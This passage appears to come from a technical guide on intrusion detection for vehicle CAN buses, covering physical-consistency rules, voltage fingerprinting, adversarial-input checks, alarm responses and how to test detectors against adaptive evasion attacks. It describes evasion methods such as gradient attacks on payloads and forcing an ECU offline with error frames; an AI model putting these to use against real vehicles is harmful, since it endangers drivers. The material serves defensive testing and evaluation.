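| Range | 0 to 250 km/h, changing by at most 4 km/h in 0.1 seconds | Impossible values and sudden jumps | A gradual false change |
| Physical consistency | Within 5 km/h of the speed calculated from the wheels | A false speed from one ECU | Smaller errors, or an attacker who controls both sources |

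A rule may be useful even if an attacker can satisfy it. An attacker who stays within the limit on changes in speed needs at least half a second to build up an error of 20 km/h, which gives the other checks time to respond.

These rules need almost no computation, and most of the effort is in engineering them. For example, wheels can spin or lock on ice, so the consistency rule needs an exception for those conditions, which an attacker may be able to imitate. Some checks also can't be done by a central monitor alone. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025), detecting misuse of the CAN protocol usually requires software in every ECU and additional hardware.

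Rules can still raise many false alarms. The survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* lists a message-interval detector that combined a threshold with fuzzy logic. It caught 99.98 per cent of attacks on a real car, with a false-positive rate of 0.294 per cent. If that rate applies to individual frames, a bus carrying 2,600 frames a second would produce seven or eight false alarms a second.

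Software can also find physical rules. *ATHENA* (2025) describes software that searches recordings of normal driving for conditions that always occur together. It drops redundant rules, which slow detection without improving it, and ignores conditions that occur too rarely. Emergency braking may therefore have no rule of its own, even though false data could be especially harmful during it.

### A second detector with different evidence

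A second detector is most useful if it relies on evidence outside the payload. ECUs differ slightly in clock speed and transmitter voltage, so a monitor can use these differences to estimate which ECU sent a frame. This can expose a masquerade even if the payload is perfect, but not a compromised ECU that sends false values under its own identifier, because its clock and voltages match that identifier.

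Attackers can imitate a clock by adjusting when they transmit. Voltages vary with temperature, so the monitor has to keep updating its voltage profiles. An attacker who transmits at the same time as the victim during an update can make the monitor learn the combined signal as the victim's own.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these signatures. Shahriar and colleagues' CANShield paper cites work disproving the assumption that each ECU's signature is unique. Serag and colleagues judge that some recent methods raise so few false alarms that they can be used to trigger blocking. A monitor connected to both ends of the bus can also locate the transmitter to within about 10 centimetres by comparing arrival times, even if the attacker has attached extra hardware. This requires additional wiring and a very precise timer.

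As with model ensembles, a second detector helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a payload detector and a voltage detector each miss 20 per cent of attacks, and the car raises an alarm if either one does. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of attacks get past both. If one altered message fools both, up to 20 per cent can. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

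To measure the last term, the tester has to run both detectors on the same attacks, rather than test them separately, and count the attacks that both miss. Some of the attacks should be designed to fool both at once. This takes a large sample. Four joint misses in 100 attacks are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per cent, while 40 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 3 to 5 per cent.

### Checks for adversarial inputs

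An adversarial-input check tests for signs that someone has altered an input to fool the model. In 2022, Aliyu and colleagues tried one on their federated forest, which classifies traffic by how often identifiers recur. They compared batches of incoming samples with batches of known ones using maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two batches' averages for any function in a chosen family. The check flags a batch if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

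The table shows how much each attack damaged the forest and how large a batch the check needed to detect it. The batches mixed all the traffic classes, except at the 0.29 budget, where the reported result comes from tests on separate classes.

| Alteration | Forest's accuracy | Batch needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | Not applicable |
| FGSM, budget 0.50 | 20% | 50 samples |
| FGSM, budget 0.36 | 18% | 100 samples |
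| FGSM, budget 0.29 | 18% | Not noticed |
| Prepared on a support vector machine | 21% | 100 samples |
| Prepared on a decision tree | 34% | Not noticed |

Reducing the FGSM budget from 0.36 to 0.29 kept the check from detecting the attack but did not make the attack less harmful. The check also doesn't identify which sample in a batch is altered, and at its 5 per cent threshold, about one clean batch in 20 should fail by chance.

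The researchers retrained the forest with an extra "adversarial" class to detect single altered samples. Overall accuracy was 98 per cent when this class contained two types of attack, but only 63 per cent when it contained all four types they tried.

They also considered an attacker who knows about the check, but this attacker only combined several attack methods or mixed altered samples with normal ones, and did not optimise inputs against the check itself. Even this attacker weakened the check. For the strongest FGSM attack, the check's confidence fell markedly once about 40 per cent of the batch was normal. On a CAN bus, uncompromised ECUs would provide that normal traffic anyway.

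*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) looks for signs of altered inputs in the power a chip uses while it runs the model. It records the power during the network's last layer, using a small resistor in the supply line. It then filters the recording and compares it with recordings of harmless inputs in the class the model has just predicted. If the match is unusually poor, it flags the input.

In 318,400 tests with harmless and altered inputs on two microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 altered inputs and raised no false alarms. The tested models classified images and spoken keywords, so the result may not carry over to vehicle traffic. For example, a replayed CAN payload is genuine data, so it might well produce a normal power recording.

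The AdvScan paper describes a one-sample t-test with a threshold of 0.00001. Applied to 100 stored recordings, the textbook formula tests whether the new value equals their average, and it would flag roughly 60 per cent of harmless inputs. A rebuilt version of AdvScan needs to use the spread of individual recordings instead.

Running AdvScan on the chip adds about 1.6 milliseconds to an inference that takes just under 1 millisecond. At 2,600 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.4 milliseconds, so the check is too slow for a model that classifies every frame. It could keep up with a model that classifies separate windows of 40 frames, which arrive every 15 milliseconds. Each combination of chip and model needs its own reference recordings, so a model update would require new ones. Ageing hardware can also require recalibration.

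Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan against an attacker who knew its method and threshold. The attacker started with a strong alteration and weakened it until AdvScan stopped flagging the input. In 500 runs, no input both fooled the model and escaped AdvScan. However, the attacker never tried to shape the power use. A stronger attacker could search for an input that fools the model while keeping the last layer's activity close to normal, so AdvScan's resistance to a fully adaptive attack remains unknown.

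### Responding to an alarm

The car's response should depend on how reliable the evidence is and how much harm a false alarm would do. A cautious scheme might be:

| Response | Evidence required | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any unusual score | Storage and analysts' time |
| Warn the driver | Repeated alarms, or two detectors that agree | Distraction and lost trust |
| Degrade a function | An alarm about data that the function uses | Less comfort, such as heavy steering |
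| Block a frame | A wrong tag or a broken fixed rule | Loss of genuine data if the rule is wrong |

Even a detector that meets the gateway requirement would raise false alarms every day in a large fleet. A false alarm that made the steering heavy would be a nuisance, but one that blocked brake data would make the detector a safety hazard, even without an attacker.

Blocking is particularly risky on CAN because repeated false alarms can disconnect a working ECU. The usual method is to destroy the frame by sending an error signal during its transmission. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes an earlier detector, iForest, that does this to random frames and false gear or engine-speed readings. Each destroyed frame adds 8 to the sender's error counter, and the sender disconnects when the counter passes 255. ECUs normally retry at once, so wrongly destroying the same frame 32 times in a row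 can disconnect the ECU in about ten milliseconds on a 500 kbit/s bus. Turning off automatic retries slows this to about a third of a second for a frame sent every 10 milliseconds.

There is also very little time to check a frame, because receivers on the same bus accept it about 50 microseconds after its last payload bit. A simple rule can finish in that time, but a large recurrent model on a microcontroller probably can't. A gateway can hold a frame until the model has checked it, but this delays genuine traffic too.

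Serag and colleagues warn against disconnecting a safety-critical ECU just because some of its messages are malicious. If a compromised brake controller is attacking the entertainment unit, for instance, switching off the brake controller would be the wrong response. Alerts between ECUs also need authentication, or an attacker could send false ones to shut functions down.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a gradual response for self-driving cars called RAIL. It combines three warning signs, each scored from 0 to 1: how far the car's path deviates from the plan ($c$), how close a collision is ($t$) and how unusual the lidar readings are ($l$). With the paper's weights, the risk score is

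$$R = 1 - (1 - 0.3c)(1 - 0.4t)(1 - 0.3l)$$

If $c$ is 0.9, $t$ is 0.5 and $l$ is zero, the risk is 0.42, which is above the threshold of 0.3. RAIL then picks a protective action, such as a speed cap, and blends it with the driving software's command, giving the protective action more influence as the risk rises. A person can take over at any time. A weakness of the formula is that even the largest possible path deviation scores only 0.3 on its own, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

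Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in two driving simulators but ran the attacks in only one. Their "CAN injection" shifted the steering or acceleration command by up to half its full range for five seconds in every 30, without sending any CAN frames. With RAIL, 34 per cent of attacked drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier human-in-the-loop method. Human takeovers fell from 74 to 37 per cent of drives.

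The comparison needs explaining before anyone relies on it, because the paper reports that the earlier method also completed 62 per cent of drives without colliding or leaving the road, and 62 and 65 add up to more than 100. The simulated attack also changed the command before it reached RAIL's safety layer, which could then correct it. An attacker who sent false frames straight to the steering ECU would bypass that layer. The researchers leave hardware tests and stronger attacks to future work.

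### Protecting the model on the device

With secure boot, the ECU checks a signature on each piece of software before running it. Together with signed updates, this prevents an attacker from permanently replacing the weights or raising the threshold. It doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw after start-up to change the weights in working memory. Secure boot also slows start-up, which matters for an ECU that has to join the bus quickly.

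Attestation covers part of this gap by requiring the ECU to prove to a second device that its software is unchanged. Serag and colleagues note that such protections often need extra computation and special hardware, and that researchers have not evaluated many of them on CAN systems.

Isolated execution puts the model, its threshold and the key for signing alarms in a protected part of the processor. An attacker who takes over the gateway's ordinary software can't read or change them, but could still withhold traffic from the detector or discard its alarms. To reveal this, the protected part could send a signed message every second with the number of frames it has processed. Another ECU on the same bus would raise an alarm if the count was wrong or the messages stopped. Isolated execution needs more memory and a suitable processor, and it adds some delay when data crosses into the protected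 part.

The detector should also hide its scores and reveal only whether it has raised an alarm. A search that flips one bit at a time depends on seeing the score fall slightly after a good choice. If the attacker sees only "alarm" after every flip, they can't tell which early flips helped. Hiding scores takes almost no effort, though engineers need a protected way to read them when they investigate a fault. Hidden scores don't stop attacks prepared on a surrogate model.

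An attacker with physical access may not need the scores. Paul and Zuzak point out that earlier researchers recovered cryptographic keys from small changes in supply voltage, the same kind of signal that AdvScan uses for defence.

### Whether rules and authentication are enough

Some evidence suggests that a car doesn't need a learned detector. Serag and colleagues conclude that CAN is easier to secure than many people think, and they find effective defences against seven of the ten kinds of message-integrity attack they review. Central authentication can prevent impersonation. A manufacturer also knows its own signal layouts, so it can write physical rules that outside researchers can't. Adding a learned detector gives attackers another target, since Hossain and Moriano note that attackers can manipulate a learned boundary with frames that obey the CAN protocol.

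One argument for learned detectors is that they can catch attacks no rule covers. Hossain and Moriano say that rules generalise poorly to new attacks and need frequent updates. Shahriar and colleagues argue that only payload analysis can expose an advanced masquerade attack, and that authentication on CAN is costly and cryptographically weak. According to *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026), simple rules score almost perfectly on HCRL's dataset largely because of how the lab built it. The same rules do worse on ROAD, where attackers reuse legitimate identifiers.

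*Deep Defence on Wheels* goes further and claims that machine learning has superseded rules. But one result it cites in favour of learning, an accuracy above 99.5 per cent, also comes from the Car-Hacking dataset, whose flaws can inflate the scores of learned detectors as easily as those of rules.

The strongest argument for using a model is that a compromised ECU can send false data under its own identifier. The tag, timing and voltages are all correct, so the only evidence is that the data doesn't fit with data from the rest of the car. A fixed rule can catch a false road speed by checking it against the wheel speeds, but Serag and colleagues say that modelling a whole vehicle remains difficult. A learned detector might find relations between signals that engineers missed, but the low detection rates for replayed payloads show that it can't be relied on to do so.

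The manufacturer should therefore put authentication, gateway filtering and rules in place first, then measure how many more attacks a model detects. If the rules catch 900 of 1,000 attacks and the model catches 800, the model could add between 0 and 100 detections. Five more would hardly justify doubling the false alarms, but 60 more, mostly of false data from compromised ECUs, probably would.

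## Testing the detector against attack before release

To learn how many attacks a model catches beyond the rules, the manufacturer has to test it, and the test is useful only if the tester tries hard to defeat the detector. An early mistake, such as training and testing on the same drive, can spoil every later result, so the order matters:

1. Freeze the model, its threshold and its settings.
2. Choose test drives and vehicles that played no part in training or calibration.
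3. Measure recall for each type of attack, and false alarms per hour, on unaltered traffic.
4. Attack the detector at each level of knowledge in the threat model, within the vehicle's limits.
5. Add attacks designed against this detector and its defences.
6. Check that the altered attacks would still do harm.
7. Repeat the tests on the ECU that will run the detector, and measure the delay.
8. Report the worst result beside the average.

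### Freezing the detector and separating the drives

The tester records a hash of the weights, threshold, feature settings and software version, and every test uses that combination. Otherwise a developer could report recall at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one, even though no single version of the detector achieves both results. If the developers change the model after seeing the results, they need new test drives, because the results from the old ones may have influenced the changes.

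Many studies shuffle all the frames and set some aside for testing, which makes the test far too easy. Suppose an ID appears every 10 milliseconds and the tester picks 30 per cent of the frames at random. For 91 per cent of the test frames, at least one of the two neighbouring frames with the same ID is in the training set. Its payload is often almost identical, so the test mainly measures how well the model has memorised the drive.

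Each drive should therefore go entirely to training, calibration or testing, and any edited copy of a recording should go in the same set as the original. Longari and colleagues took their training and test sequences from separate portions of the data and spaced the attacks on each ID at least a minute apart. That is much safer than shuffling, though their ReCAN traffic all came from one car. A manufacturer can also keep a few cars out of development entirely. If recall is 90 per cent on new drives in the cars used in development but 70 per cent in a new car, the detector has learned the peculiarities of the development cars. A supervised classifier should also be tested on a type of attack absent from its training data.

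### Attacking the frozen detector

The tester runs each malicious sequence through the detector unaltered and saves the verdict before altering the sequence. Without the saved verdict, the tester can't tell whether the alteration hid the attack or the detector would have missed it anyway.

The first altered attacks should assume full knowledge of the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) allows part of a defence to be secret only if that part is easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract. A detector's weights meet neither condition, because every car carries them. The tester then repeats the attacks using surrogate models trained on the same data as the detector and on data from another car. These runs simulate an attacker who knows less about the detector, and they can also reveal that a direct attack wasn't working.

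The 50 steps that Longari and colleagues allowed are too few for a worst-case test. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini suggests 1,000 steps as a safe initial setting, with random starting points. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the detector's recall noticeably, the shorter search hadn't finished.

Tests should also cover several budgets, meaning limits on how much an attack may change the input. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at others, so they plot accuracy against budget rather than relying on a single value. For an eight-bit signal, budgets of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps would give a usable curve.

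### Attacks designed against the defence

To design an adaptive attack, a tester first asks why existing attacks might fail on this detector. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have defeated all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also conclude that these attacks needn't be complicated, because a complex defence often depends on only a few components.

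Designers can easily misjudge what counts as an adaptive attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's designers had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each sample, and they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper.

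For a car with several checks, the tester can combine them all into one search. If check $i$ gives the message $x'$ a score $S_i(x')$ and raises an alarm above $\theta_i$, the attacker wants

$$\min_{x' \in D \cap H} \; \sum_i \max\big(0,\; S_i(x') - \theta_i\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of frames a CAN controller can send and $H$ the set that still does harm. A total of zero means that the message passes every check. Suppose the payload detector scores a message at 0.7 with a threshold of 0.5, and a second detector scores it at 0.3 with a threshold of 0.4. The total is 0.2, all of it from the payload detector. The search can let the second score rise to 0.4 at no cost while it lowers the first, a trade that an attack on the payload detector alone would never look for.

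Some defences require the attacker to change the search method. If the detector adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker can leave it out of the backward calculation. If the detector has memory, the attacker needs to search over the whole sequence of frames at once, because changing an early frame may make later ones easier to hide.

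General attack tools are useful as a minimum test. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in this field. Its main gradient attack, APGD, sets its own step size. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), APGD was almost always stronger than PGD with momentum, whatever the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack.

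AutoAttack comes from image research, however, and doesn't account for CAN's limits or for harm to a car. One of its attacks also uses a loss that needs at least four classes, so that attack can't run on a detector that only separates benign from malicious. A tester would have to replace that loss with the anomaly score and add the vehicle's constraints to all four attacks.

### Harm, hardware and delay

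Each altered sequence has one of three outcomes: the detector catches it, it passes but no longer does harm, or it passes and does harm. Under the gateway requirement, only the last is a failure. The tester can sort most sequences by calculation, using the physical limits in the requirement, then replay a sample to the real receiving ECU on a bench. The replay matters because an ECU may ignore a value that looks dangerous on paper, or react badly to one that looks harmless.

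Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against realistic attacks. That is less certain on a CAN bus, where a small change to a message can undo the attack. For instance, if the lowest three bits of a byte hold the status of a reversing light, changing that byte by 5 may switch the light back.

The tests so far can run on an ordinary computer, but the car will run a different version of the model. Engineers often store weights as eight-bit integers to save memory on an ECU. This shifts every score slightly, so a frame that scored just above the threshold may pass. The tester should repeat at least the strongest attacks on the exact software and hardware that will go into the car.

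Detection delay includes the time to collect a window of frames, compute its score and send the alarm. If a detector scores separate windows of 40 frames for an ID sent every 10 milliseconds, it produces a result every 0.4 seconds. An attack that starts halfway through a window may not be detectable until the next window is complete, 0.6 seconds after the attack began. If the alarm is due within one second, that leaves 0.4 seconds to compute the score and send the alarm. The slowest cases matter more than the average, so the report should give the longest delay and the 99.9th percentile.

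The tester should also measure delay on a full bus. At 2,000 frames a second, the detector has 0.5 milliseconds for each frame. An attacker who sends empty frames on a 500 kbit/s bus can raise the rate to roughly 10,000 a second, which leaves 0.1 milliseconds. A detector that falls behind has to skip frames, and the attacker can hide malicious frames among the ones it skips.

Prepared attacks need a separate timing test, because an attacker may have to wait for suitable traffic. Longari and colleagues searched their recordings for places where at least ten preceding packets matched those before the original attack. For the two vulnerable IDs, they found nearly 1,800 such places for a single sequence. When they injected the attack at places with longer matches, averaging 38 identical packets, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A manufacturer can run the same search on its own recorded drives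 to see how often an attacker would have an opportunity.

### A worked example: five detectors on ROAD

Hossain and Moriano tested their five classifiers, which use only the payload as input, on six types of attack from ROAD. One sends random frames (fuzzing). The others falsify the coolant temperature, the speedometer, the reversing light (once to "off" and once to "on") and the four wheel speeds (the "correlated-signal attack" in ROAD). They merged and shuffled 1,551,508 frames, then used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing.

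Hossain and Moriano altered the payloads with FGSM, BIM and PGD, allowing each byte to change by at most 1 or at most 5 out of 255. They kept the ID and length fixed and every altered byte a whole number. They calculated all the changes using the neural network, then gave the resulting frames to the four tree-based models. This means they attacked only the network directly and tested the trees with transferred attacks, although their threat model assumes full knowledge throughout. They don't claim that the altered frames keep their physical effect.

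The table gives the percentage of malicious frames that three of the models missed when the frames were unaltered, altered with FGSM, and altered with PGD. Both attacks used a budget of 5. The numbers of altered frames follow from the reported counts and rates.

| Attack | Malicious frames: original, altered | Decision tree | Extra trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1,061, about 630 | 0 → 0 → 31 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 2 → 4 → 4 |
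| Coolant temperature | 88, 6 | 30 → 67 → 67 | 31 → 67 → 67 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| Speedometer | 17,221, about 14,840 | 3 → 0.1 → 45 | 3 → 1 → 19 | 25 → 21 → 21 |
| Reversing light off | 10,605, about 6,390 | 43 → 44 → 95 | 43 → 44 → 99.7 | 63 → 71 → 86 |
| Reversing light on | 15,195, about 15,195 | 2 → 2 → 95 | 2 → 2 → 50 | 11 → 11 → 46 |
| Correlated signals | 5,493, none | No result | No result | No result |

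Hossain and Moriano conclude that the models resist forced false alarms but miss many more attacks once those attacks are altered, and that the extra trees model offers the best balance. The finding about missed attacks is reasonably well supported for projected gradient descent (PGD), but the rest needs a closer reading.

### Success rates and what the detector had already missed

Hossain and Moriano define attack success as the share of altered malicious frames that the detector misses, which includes frames it already missed before they were altered. On the light-off attack, the decision tree missed 4,590 of 10,605 unaltered frames, or 43.3 per cent. FGSM, a one-step attack, raised the miss rate only to 43.8 per cent, while PGD raised it to 81 per cent with a budget of 1 and 95 per cent with a budget of 5.

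If $m_0$ is the miss rate before the alteration and $m_1$ the rate after it, the share of detected frames that the attack managed to hide is

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

provided that no missed frame became detectable. This comes to about 1 per cent for FGSM and 92 per cent for PGD.

Both calculations assume that the frames are the same before and after the attack, but about 4,220 of the original light-off frames are missing from the altered set. Depending on which frames are missing, the tree's original miss rate on the rest could have been between 6 and 72 per cent. The 43.8 per cent could therefore mean that the attack was highly effective or that it made the frames easier to detect. Missing frames may also explain why the tree's misses on the speedometer attack fell from 570 to 13 under FGSM, since about 2,380 frames are missing there. Saved results for each frame would settle the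 question.

The miss rate was high even before the attack, when all four tree-based models missed between 4,590 and 4,650 of the light-off frames. The most likely reason is that those payloads also occur in normal traffic. If so, no model given only the payload can separate the light-off frames from normal ones, and adding the ID and the surrounding frames would help more than any robust training.

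For both reversing-light attacks, the numbers of benign and malicious frames and every count of errors before alteration are multiples of three. This is very unlikely to be chance, so each frame probably appears three times. If so, a random shuffle would put copies of most test frames in the training set, and the 10,605 malicious frames would include only 3,535 distinct ones. Removing exact duplicates of whole recordings before the split prevents this and takes a few minutes.

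### Results that show less than they seem to

The neural network's 100 per cent miss rate on the coolant attack is based on only six altered frames. The network had also missed all 88 original frames, so the alterations could not have lowered its detection rate. Even if the six frames were independent, missing all six would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true miss rate is above 61 per cent.

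No altered malicious frames from the correlated-signal attack reached the detectors, so none were missed. Hossain and Moriano explain that they discarded frames that broke CAN's rules. It is hard to see why all 5,493 would break them, since limiting each byte to the range from 0 to 255 and rounding it always gives a valid payload. The models' F-scores of about 1.00 on this attack presumably describe benign frames only. A test report should mark this attack as "not tested", because these results are not evidence of robustness.

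FGSM and BIM gave the same number of missed frames at budgets of 1 and 5 in every case but one. On the light-on attack, where the number of frames stayed the same, each of the four tree-based models also missed as many frames after FGSM as before it. This suggests that the attack left most frames unchanged. The sigmoid function that squeezes the network's output to between 0 and 1 may be the cause. When its input is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero, so FGSM leaves the frame unchanged at any budget. Calculating the gradient from the value before the sigmoid would avoid the problem.

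The one exception, extra trees on the speedometer attack, is also suspicious because the model missed 276 frames with a budget of 1 but only 112 with a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so a competent search should cause at least as many misses with it.

PGD starts from a random point, so it changes the frames even when the gradient is zero. Part of its effect on the trees may therefore come from random noise, and a run with random changes of the same size would show how much. On the speedometer attack, PGD frames left the network's miss rate at 21 per cent but raised XGBoost's to 50 per cent. As with CANdito, the direct attack was probably too weak, so the network's apparent resistance is only weak evidence that it is robust.

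Some of the summary scores are also inconsistent with the counts. After FGSM with a budget of 5 on the light-on attack, the decision tree has 273 missed frames and 2,025 false alarms, which would give an MCC of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.10. Hossain and Moriano calculated the counts on separate benign and malicious sets and the MCC on a mixed one, so the attack may have had quite different effects in the two runs. They have published their code, and anyone relying on these figures should rerun it first.

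Their tests also understate what an attacker could do to the trees, because they omitted the branch-following method that Aloraini and Javed used.

### The worst case beside the average

Averages can make the choice between two detectors depend on a handful of frames. Across the five attacks with results, PGD with a budget of 5 gives extra trees an average miss rate of 47 per cent and the neural network 51 per cent. Without the six coolant frames, the averages are 42 and 39 per cent, and the ranking reverses. Extra trees also missed 99.7 per cent of the altered light-off frames, which a reader could not tell from either average. Hossain and Moriano describe attack success rates against this model as generally below 60 per cent. That is true of most of the attacks, but not of the light-off attack, which matters most to an attacker.

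The report should have a row for every combination of attack type, knowledge level and vehicle. Each row should include the number of independent sequences, the recall before alteration, the lowest recall after alteration, and the attack that caused that lowest recall. A clearly labelled average can appear below the rows. If the detector monitors many IDs, the report should also include the ID on which it performs worst, because an attacker will choose that one.

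### From a false-alarm rate to a workload

The decision tree raised 941 false alarms on 450,554 benign frames, a rate of 0.21 per cent. At an assumed 2,000 frames a second, a bus carries 7.2 million frames an hour, so the tree would raise about 15,000 false alarms an hour. The gateway requirement allows one per 1,000 hours, about 15 million times fewer.

Later processing can close part of this gap, for example by raising an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. The tester should then measure recall and delay with that rule switched on, because an attacker can try to stay below the number of frames that triggers an alarm. It also helps to report the number of separate incidents alongside the number of flagged frames, because a thousand flagged frames within one minute bother the driver once, while the same thousand spread over a month would make drivers stop trusting the detector.

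Testers also need to convert small false alarm rates into alarms per hour when an attacker forces the alarms. On benign frames from the coolant recordings, the network raised no false alarms before alteration and 746 after PGD with a budget of 5, or 1.8 per cent of the altered frames. An attacker who altered every frame of an ID sent 100 times a second would cause about 6,500 false alarms an hour, which a manufacturer could not tolerate. Hossain and Moriano call the network the most robust of the five on benign traffic, and it was the most robust under most of the other attacks.

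### How many trials are enough

If a detector misses none of $n$ independent attacks, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses no attacks in 300 independent trials, its estimated miss rate is below about 1 per cent, whereas with only 30 trials the limit is about 10 per cent.

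Under the gateway requirement, the detector must catch at least 95 per cent of test sequences. The table shows how many misses a test can contain and still demonstrate this at 95 per cent confidence. The last column gives the chance that a detector with a true recall of 97 per cent would pass.

| Independent sequences | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 97% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
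| 124 | 2 | 28% |
| 208 | 5 | 41% |
| 336 | 10 | 57% |

Most detectors that are only slightly better than required will fail a small test, so a developer who expects a narrow pass should plan for several hundred sequences. The tester has to fix the number beforehand, because adding sequences until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence meaningless.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more data. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a detector raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 3,000 hours of attack-free driving with no false alarms, or about 4,700 hours if there is one. A hundred test cars could supply 3,000 hours by driving 30 hours each. ROAD has about three hours of normal traffic, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on it could only be shown to raise fewer than roughly one an hour.

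These rules count independent trials, and frames from one injected sequence are not independent. If an attacker sends the same false speed 500 times, the detector will probably catch all 500 frames or none. With $n$ frames in sequences of $m$ frames each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes within a sequence, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

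If a tester has 20 sequences of 500 frames and the correlation is 0.5, the 10,000 frames give about as much information as 40 independent trials. It is usually simpler to count each sequence as one trial, as in the gateway requirement. Sequences from the same drive share a road, driver and temperature, so the tester should use sequences from many drives.

Such a test cannot guarantee robustness against a determined attacker, however large the sample. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. The confidence limits therefore apply only to the kinds of sequence and the search methods used in the test.

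### Signs of false robustness

When an attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be broken. Carlini and colleagues published a list of checks for distinguishing the two cases in 2019. The list is still in use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) bases its own tests on it. The table adapts several such checks to CAN.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
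|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | Badly chosen step size, or an error in the loop | Try several step sizes and plot the score at each step |
| Frames from a surrogate hide more than a direct attack | The detector's gradient is no use to the attacker | Start from the surrogate's frames, or use a search without gradients |
| Recall is the same at every budget | Zero gradient, or rounding that cancels the changes | Count how many bytes actually changed |
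| Recall stays high with no limit on the change | The search is broken | Lift the harm constraint and confirm that the genuine frame passes |
| Random changes work as well as computed ones | The gradient carries no information | Attack the score before its final scaling |
| Few or no altered frames reach the detector | A filter or a data error removed them | Report the case as untested |

The fourth check works because an attacker with no limits could turn the malicious frame into the one the legitimate ECU would have sent. If the search for an attack fails even without limits, it can't be relied on when only smaller changes are allowed.

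*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that gradient masking often fails against gradient-free searches, transferred attacks or adaptive attacks. Each test should therefore include at least one search that uses only the detector's score, such as flipping one bit at a time, and one that uses only whether the detector raises an alarm.

The attack code needs testing too. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and measured how close each came to the best result all the attacks could achieve together. On one set of images, APGD reached 90.9 per cent of that standard in one library and 26 per cent in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Hossain and Moriano used the same toolbox, though not APGD. A tester can catch many of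 these faults by first running the code on a deliberately weak detector, such as the toy detector with the score $2a - b$, where the right answer is easy to work out by hand.

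## Release criteria, regulation and monitoring in the field

Before testing starts, the manufacturer should write down the limits it will use to judge the results and, for each limit, what the car will do if the detector doesn't meet it. Otherwise a team with a launch date will tend to find reasons why a bad result doesn't matter.

### A release sheet for the gateway detector

The gateway detector specified earlier switches the steering to a fixed, heavier level of assistance when it raises an alarm. The sheet below covers one frozen version of the detector. All the limits and results are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own limits from its risk assessment.

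A sequence counts as a miss if any search finds a version that still does harm without triggering an alarm within one second. The limit of 10 misses in 336 sequences comes from the gateway requirement of 95 per cent recall at 95 per cent confidence, and the limit of 2 corresponds to 98 per cent recall.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Fallback if the limit is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual false speed, full knowledge | 10 misses in 336 | 8 | Add an authentication tag to the road-speed frame |
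| Gradual false speed, surrogate from another car | 10 misses in 336 | 5 | Add the tag |
| Replayed speed, full knowledge | 10 misses in 336 | 31 | Add the tag |
| Replayed speed, surrogate from another car | 10 misses in 336 | 12 | Add the tag |
| Either attack, missed by both the detector and the fixed rules | 2 misses in 336 | 2 | Fixed steering assistance whenever wheel slip suspends the speed-consistency rule |
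| False alarms | 1 per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence | 1 in 5,000 hours | Alarms go only to the log |
| Longest delay, normal traffic | 1 second | 0.8 seconds | Shorter windows and a full retest |
| Longest delay, full bus | 1 second | 1.4 seconds | The message-rate rule switches the steering by itself |

This detector fails to meet three of its eight limits. It can go into the car only if the road-speed frame carries a tag and the rate rule can switch the steering without the detector. Its average recall over the four recall rows is 95.8 per cent, which would have looked like a pass.

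The tag is still useful against replays, even though the detector and the fixed rules together missed only two sequences. The speed-consistency rule works only while the wheel speeds are genuine, and the tag doesn't depend on them.

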